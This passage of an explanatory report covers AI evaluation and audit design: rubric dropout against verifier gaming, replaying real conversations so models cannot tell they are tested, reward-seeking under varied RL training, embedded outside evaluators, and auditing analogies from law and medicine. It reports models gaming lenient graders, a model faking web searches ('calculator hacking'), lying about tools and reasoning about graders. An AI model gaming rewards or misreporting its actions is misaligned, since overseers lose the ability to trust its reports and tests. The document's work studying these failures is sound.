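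Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. By step 600, the largest model's science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8 respectively. A developer who can use the stronger judge would do better to stop training at the peak, with or without dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when training has passed the peak.

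In medicine, dropping 50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the largest model scored slightly below the one trained without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. This scored 27.0, the lowest of the medical runs with that model, though the difference from 28.2 could again be due to chance.

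Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all require a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. In the six comparisons Yang and colleagues report, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. However, the largest gain was on the medical test with the 4-billion-parameter model, where they ran each method twice and compared only the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

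Dropout uses a random subset of the rubric's criteria, so it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. It also offers little protection against a trick that works on most criteria at once, such as mentioning every topic vaguely to a lenient verifier. For the largest medical model, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger judge rejected was 40.4% without dropout and 37.2% with 50% dropout.

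### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, is designed to resemble real use so closely that a model has few signs it is being tested. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulation.

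Researchers simulated conversations with four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A detector that recognised nearly every private test classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Reasoning about the grader appeared in 0.08% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones and 76% of tests designed to tempt a model into reward hacking.

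The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation's predicted rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

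The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that nothing would change from the previous model. Before checking the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but the data did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average error was no lower. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially, it was closer for 8, but a developer doesn't know before release which kinds those will be. The researchers fixed the simulation's forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but not entirely in advance, since the forecasts included a correction to the method made after GPT-5.4's release.

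The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. The audit would still have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

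Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools that can change files or send messages, and an untested model shouldn't do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to make up the tools' responses. They then tested whether a detector could tell which of two transcripts was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

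Sampling conversations is still unlikely to catch rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so Williams and colleagues recommend keeping the tests that deliberately provoke failures.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in real use.

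For three recent GPT-5 models, the predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates ranged from roughly one in ten to one in 100,000, but much less useful for choosing between models. Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little that resembles such work.

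Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error in predicting misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of whether a model was concealing uncertainty became much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank models from four companies. The order for 11 of them almost matched the order from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement may be weaker support for the two methods than it looks, because the researchers suggest that both may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as making things up or poor judgement about what to refuse. If so, the methods share a flaw as measures of rare, dangerous behaviour, and averaging their results would not help much.

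A public collection of conversations can also become contaminated. RubricArmor trained its models on WildChat questions, and other developers can do the same. An outsider who later replays those conversations may be testing a model on its own training data.

### When varied tests become training material

Rotating tests and random rubrics both rely on variety to defeat narrow tricks, but variety in training may also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

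Training on more kinds of task discourages tricks that work on only one kind, but it can favor general reward-seeking. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one can be rewarded in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can be rewarded in 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to others. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, produced the same pattern. With enough variety, reward-seeking was dominant by the end even when it was very rare at the start.

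By the same arithmetic, any strategy that works everywhere has an advantage, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. Honest attempts and gaming earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, for example when a verifier accepts a vague answer. Variety is therefore riskier when the graders make many exploitable mistakes.

A change to training could reduce visible cheating while making the model more attentive to its grader, and a developer who looks only for cheating could miss this. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, which is a motive, from reward hacking, which is a behavior. A model seeks reward without hacking if, for example, it notices that it could rig a software test but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

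Rubric Dropout may or may not have this effect. It makes tricks aimed at one criterion less rewarding, but a model that can guess what graders generally like would do well on any subset of the criteria. On the other hand, dropout only changes how the verifier scores the same questions, which may add much less variety than new tasks would. Yang and colleagues measured how often the verifier gave undeserved credit, but that can't settle the question. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one with dropout and one without, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' test of whether a model sides with its grader.

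That test has given mixed results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect seen in o3. This was a course project on one family of models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The prediction applies to tests that affect training, so an evaluator can still rotate questions safely if developers never train on them. But if a safety test changes every three months and a developer trains on each retired version, after two years the model has practised on eight versions. It may have become safer, or better at working out what a safety test rewards, and a ninth version of the same kind won't show which. Replayed conversations would be a better check, as long as the developer keeps those out of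 training too.

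## Which changes to the audit process help, and would judgement do better than rules?

A hospital can test its chatbot on realistic, secret conversations with adults and then use it on the children's ward. A better test won't prevent this, so someone also has to record what the test covered, when the result stops being valid and what people may claim from it.

### Recording what a result covers

The hospital could begin with a scope statement that lists what the test is meant to measure and what it leaves out. It might read: "We tested whether version 3.1 sends adult surgical patients with warning signs to urgent care. We did not test advice about medicines or replies to children." This guards against scope creep, because a manager on the children's ward can see that the approval doesn't apply there. It also makes proxy substitution a little harder, because the board no longer reads "safety: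 100%".

To expose criteria drift, the hospital can number and date each version of its criteria and record the reason for every change. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it similarly published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote old bias audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data.

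A log shows that a criterion changed, but the hospital has to regrade old replies to measure the effect on scores. Suppose 190 of 200 replies passed under the old wording and 172 of the same 200 pass under the new one. The new wording alone lowers the pass rate from 95% to 86%. If next month's replies score 88% under the new wording, the chatbot has probably improved slightly, although the published figure has fallen by 7 points.

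Approvals should also expire. New York's bias audits lapse after a year, but a vendor that updates its tool every month could release eleven unaudited versions between audits. The EU AI Act instead requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. That requirement suits software better, as long as the regulator defines "substantial". The hospital could combine the two approaches by running its script after every update and repeating the full review once a year or after a major change.

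Publishing interpretations of the rules can limit the growth of ambiguity. When the two nurses disagree about whether the rule to refer patients "when appropriate" covers someone who wants to stop a painkiller, the committee can decide and publish its answer, so that the next nurse grades a similar reply the same way. In New York, one published ruling on whether the selection rate of a group of four applicants can count as the "highest" would have removed a major inconsistency between audits.

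The last safeguard is to limit what a certificate may claim. A certificate could state that version 3.1 met twenty named criteria on a given date, and the auditor's contract could bar the vendor from shortening this to "certified safe". Little direct evidence shows that any of these steps improves AI evaluation. The steps mostly help readers notice a problem, and a vendor can still put an accurate scope statement where few people will look.

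### What audit laws could require

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for laws that require audits, including that they provide for a central repository, preserve old audits and set a standard, accessible format. The format matters because New York's audits came as reports, slides and web pages, and the researchers had to write software to extract the tables or copy the figures by hand. They also recommend reporting selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

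A central register would make audits easy to find, but it would not show which of the employers missing from it are breaking the law. That would require employers to also register the tools they consider exempt and explain why.

Better reporting helps little if the client supplies a flattering sample. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least have *black-box access*, the ability to choose the system's inputs and record its outputs. The auditor then knows the results came from the system. This access doesn't require developers to reveal their code, and it lets auditors test a system before anyone uses it.

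How much evidence an auditor needs depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a starting assumption unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. They compare that assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 100 realistic applications from each of two groups, and it advances 50 from one and 36 from the other. The impact ratio is 0.72, but with so few applications the auditor can't show, at the usual 5% error rate, that the true ratio is below 0.8. The employer can keep using the tool if the law presumes that it complies, but the same data count against the employer if it has to prove compliance.

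With 1,000 applications from each group and unchanged selection rates, the auditor could show that the ratio is below 0.8. A legislature that sets the presumption and the acceptable error rate has therefore largely decided how much evidence auditors must be able to collect.

Auditors with only black-box access can't tell what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur would give auditors more access where an audit needs it, such as access to the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the development process, partly because a standard audit has to work on many different systems.

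### Evaluators inside AI companies

The case for deeper access is stronger for the most capable models. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Testing the model also doesn't show whether the company's monitoring works, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

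On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

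A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Most details of Apollo Research's terms come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

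| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out | Some sensitive information, but it can't veto a report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
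| May the evaluator disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions? | Yes, under the terms of its October assessment | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can also disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI turned down. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

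A company's formal power to redact doesn't reliably predict how much the public will learn, because evaluators who see more confidential information also have more that they can't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own risk report. METR published it in October under older terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and the company removed most of the key evidence.

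Evaluators can reduce this problem without revealing confidential information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden material. An evaluator can also check the redactions in a company's own report. METR (2026) did this for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It found five redactions and judged that the removed passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

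Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. One person told Reuters that readers can need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge the risk.

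### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

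An evaluator can depend on the company it evaluates even if it takes no payment. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

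Personal ties matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR itself would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for financial auditors. Anthropic announced METR's new terms a month after the essay appeared. They answer part of the criticism by removing the veto, but METR's authority still comes from Anthropic and not from a law.

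An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

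The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a second inspector can simply measure the smoke from the same chimney. Random assignment and central payment would transfer more easily if there were enough qualified evaluators. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a more modest change for large online platforms by limiting how many years in a row the same auditor can serve.

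### Rules and standards

These procedures leave open how detailed the criteria should be. Legal scholars distinguish a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

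A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply. Suppose a detailed rule takes 300 more hours to write than a broad standard, but reduces the time needed for each decision from seven hours to one. The rule starts to save time after

300 / (7 − 1) = 50 decisions

A hospital that grades thousands of replies will pass that point quickly. A regulator that reviews ten frontier models a year would need five years to reach it, and the rule might be obsolete by then. Kaplow's argument supports rules for frequent, similar cases and standards for rare, varied ones. Anthropic moved towards a standard in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

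Standards also help against people who obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this *creative compliance* in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). In Britain in the 1980s, a company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its group accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary by who held its shares and controlled its board. Some companies put debts in businesses they had set up to fall just outside the definition but still controlled in practice. Parliament widened the definition in 1989, and a 1994 accounting standard required companies to report the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form.

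Under such a standard, a vendor that added an emergency warning to every reply would gain nothing if the reviewer saw that the warning was useless. But McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broad principles would stay broad. Companies and their advisers want to know in advance what a principle requires, and the guidance they receive can become a new set of detailed rules. The hospital's published interpretations could have the same effect, because after fifty rulings on "when appropriate", a vendor could build its chatbot around those specific cases.

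### What rules protect against

Rules make treatment more equal because the outcome depends less on who decides. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith studied American federal courts before and after detailed sentencing guidelines took effect. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to 11%, though more consistent sentences can still be too harsh.

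Bank supervision is a closer comparison, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks and rate them on the same scale. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the examiners alternated on a fixed schedule, differences between the banks can't easily explain the gap. Trained people with legal powers and a shared rating system still reached systematically different conclusions.

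A decision based on a written rule is also easier to contest. A vendor whose chatbot scores 93 out of 100 when the pass mark is 95 can check the seven failures and appeal. If the reviewer finds only that the chatbot is "not reassuring enough", the vendor has little to dispute, and patients cannot easily tell whether the reviewer favoured a friend's company.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It still relies on judgement, but makes the reasoning visible. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to identify the dangers of their own installation and justify their precautions, instead of only following a general list.

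Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. It will examine four claims about whether models try to undermine the company's safeguards:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the first claim fails, the others may still hold, and a reader can see how much of the argument is left. But Cotra doubts that companies' current safety claims are precise enough to verify. She thinks investigators should spend more time generating new evidence about the risks, as scientists would, and less on checking the company's argument.

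Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated it as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards were still unresolved when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as finished.

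### How judgement can be gamed

When a reviewer's approval decides whether a company can release a model, the reviewer's opinion becomes a measure that the company can target. The company can choose a sympathetic reviewer, control which evidence the reviewer sees first, or keep revising an argument until it persuades. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts an unsound safety case 10% of the time. If the company can submit five versions and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

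1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

A reviewer's errors on successive versions of the same case wouldn't be fully independent. A reviewer who remembers the earlier versions might become more suspicious, but the company also learns from each rejection which weaknesses the reviewer notices. Logging every submission and giving some revised cases to a new reviewer would make repeated attempts easier to spot.

Broad standards also make gaming harder to prove. A hospital can show that a vendor added the same warning to every reply, but showing that a reviewer was lenient because of a friendship is much harder, since the same verdict could reflect an honest difference of opinion.

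### English health targets

The English waiting-time targets mentioned earlier are some of the best evidence on whether rules do more good than harm when people game them. Between 2001 and 2005, the government gave hospitals and ambulance services public star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of poorly rated services could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found large improvements in reported performance, but also gaming. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to fall under that limit.

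Some of the improvement in England was nevertheless real. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues, compared hospital waiting times in England with those in Scotland, which did not have the same regime. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, and the study found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or harmed patients' health to achieve this. A target can therefore be worth having even if some people cheat.

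This evidence transfers only partly to AI. A hospital manager can try a few ways to meet a target, but reinforcement learning can sample millions of answers and strengthen whatever earns a reward, so gaming may spread faster. Shorter waits also benefit patients directly, whereas a higher score on a multiple-choice test doesn't directly benefit anyone. But an evaluator can rerun a software test easily and without warning, which an inspector can't do with a month of ambulance calls. Bevan and Hood proposed making assessments less predictable and checking data more independently, and both would be easier with software.

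### A rule that triggers a review

Institutions can also use a rule to decide which cases need judgement, so that reviewers can spend their time on the cases most likely to matter. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work this way, and the four-fifths rule has a similar purpose.

Suppose a regulator has 630 hours to review 200 models, 20 of which are dangerous. A trigger that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 25% of the others would select 18 + 45 = 63 models. Reviewers could spend ten hours on each, compared with about three hours if they reviewed all 200. But two dangerous models would not be reviewed, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the trigger.

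The regulator could also review a random sample of the unflagged models. If it picked 20 of the 137, it would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of the two dangerous ones, but a developer could no longer assume that staying below the trigger would avoid a review.

The opposite mistake is to treat the trigger as a pass mark. American companies could once keep an entity's debts out of their accounts, in certain cases, if outside investors put up at least 3% of the entity's capital. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, warned in 1991 that 3% was a minimum and that some cases might need more. Companies and accountants came to treat 3% as enough, and the energy company Enron used such entities to hide debt before collapsing in 2001.

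To avoid this, the hospital could use its script only to reject chatbots, never to approve them. Chatbots scoring below 95 would go back to the vendor, and the rest would be reviewed by two nurses who hadn't seen the score. The nurses would write down their reasons, and the vendor could appeal to a different pair. Publishing those reasons would make later decisions more predictable, but it would also show vendors which faults the nurses tend to miss.
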